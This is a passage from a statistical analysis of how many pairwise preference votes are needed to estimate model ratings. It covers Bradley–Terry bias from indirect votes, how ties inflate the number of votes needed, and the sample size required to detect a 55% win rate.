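| 100 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The earlier figure of about 260 direct votes corresponds to an error of 3 points. With indirect votes, the error under plain Bradley–Terry never falls much below 2.5 points, because the model does not account for $k$. Correcting for $k$ removes this bias, but the simulation assumes that the developer knows $k$ exactly.

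The bias is also an assumption of the simulation, which uses the values of $k$ from the 2024 votes. With the lower value of about 1.1 from later votes, the bias would be closer to one point. Direct votes have the advantage either way, since they don't depend on $k$.

The figure of 260 leaves out ties. If 44% of votes are ties, as they were for versions of one model in Arena, the developer needs about 460 votes in total. An error of 3 points is also too large to confirm a small improvement. If the new policy truly wins 55% of the time, the developer needs about 780 votes with a winner, preferably each on a different prompt, to have an 80% chance of showing that it beats the old one.
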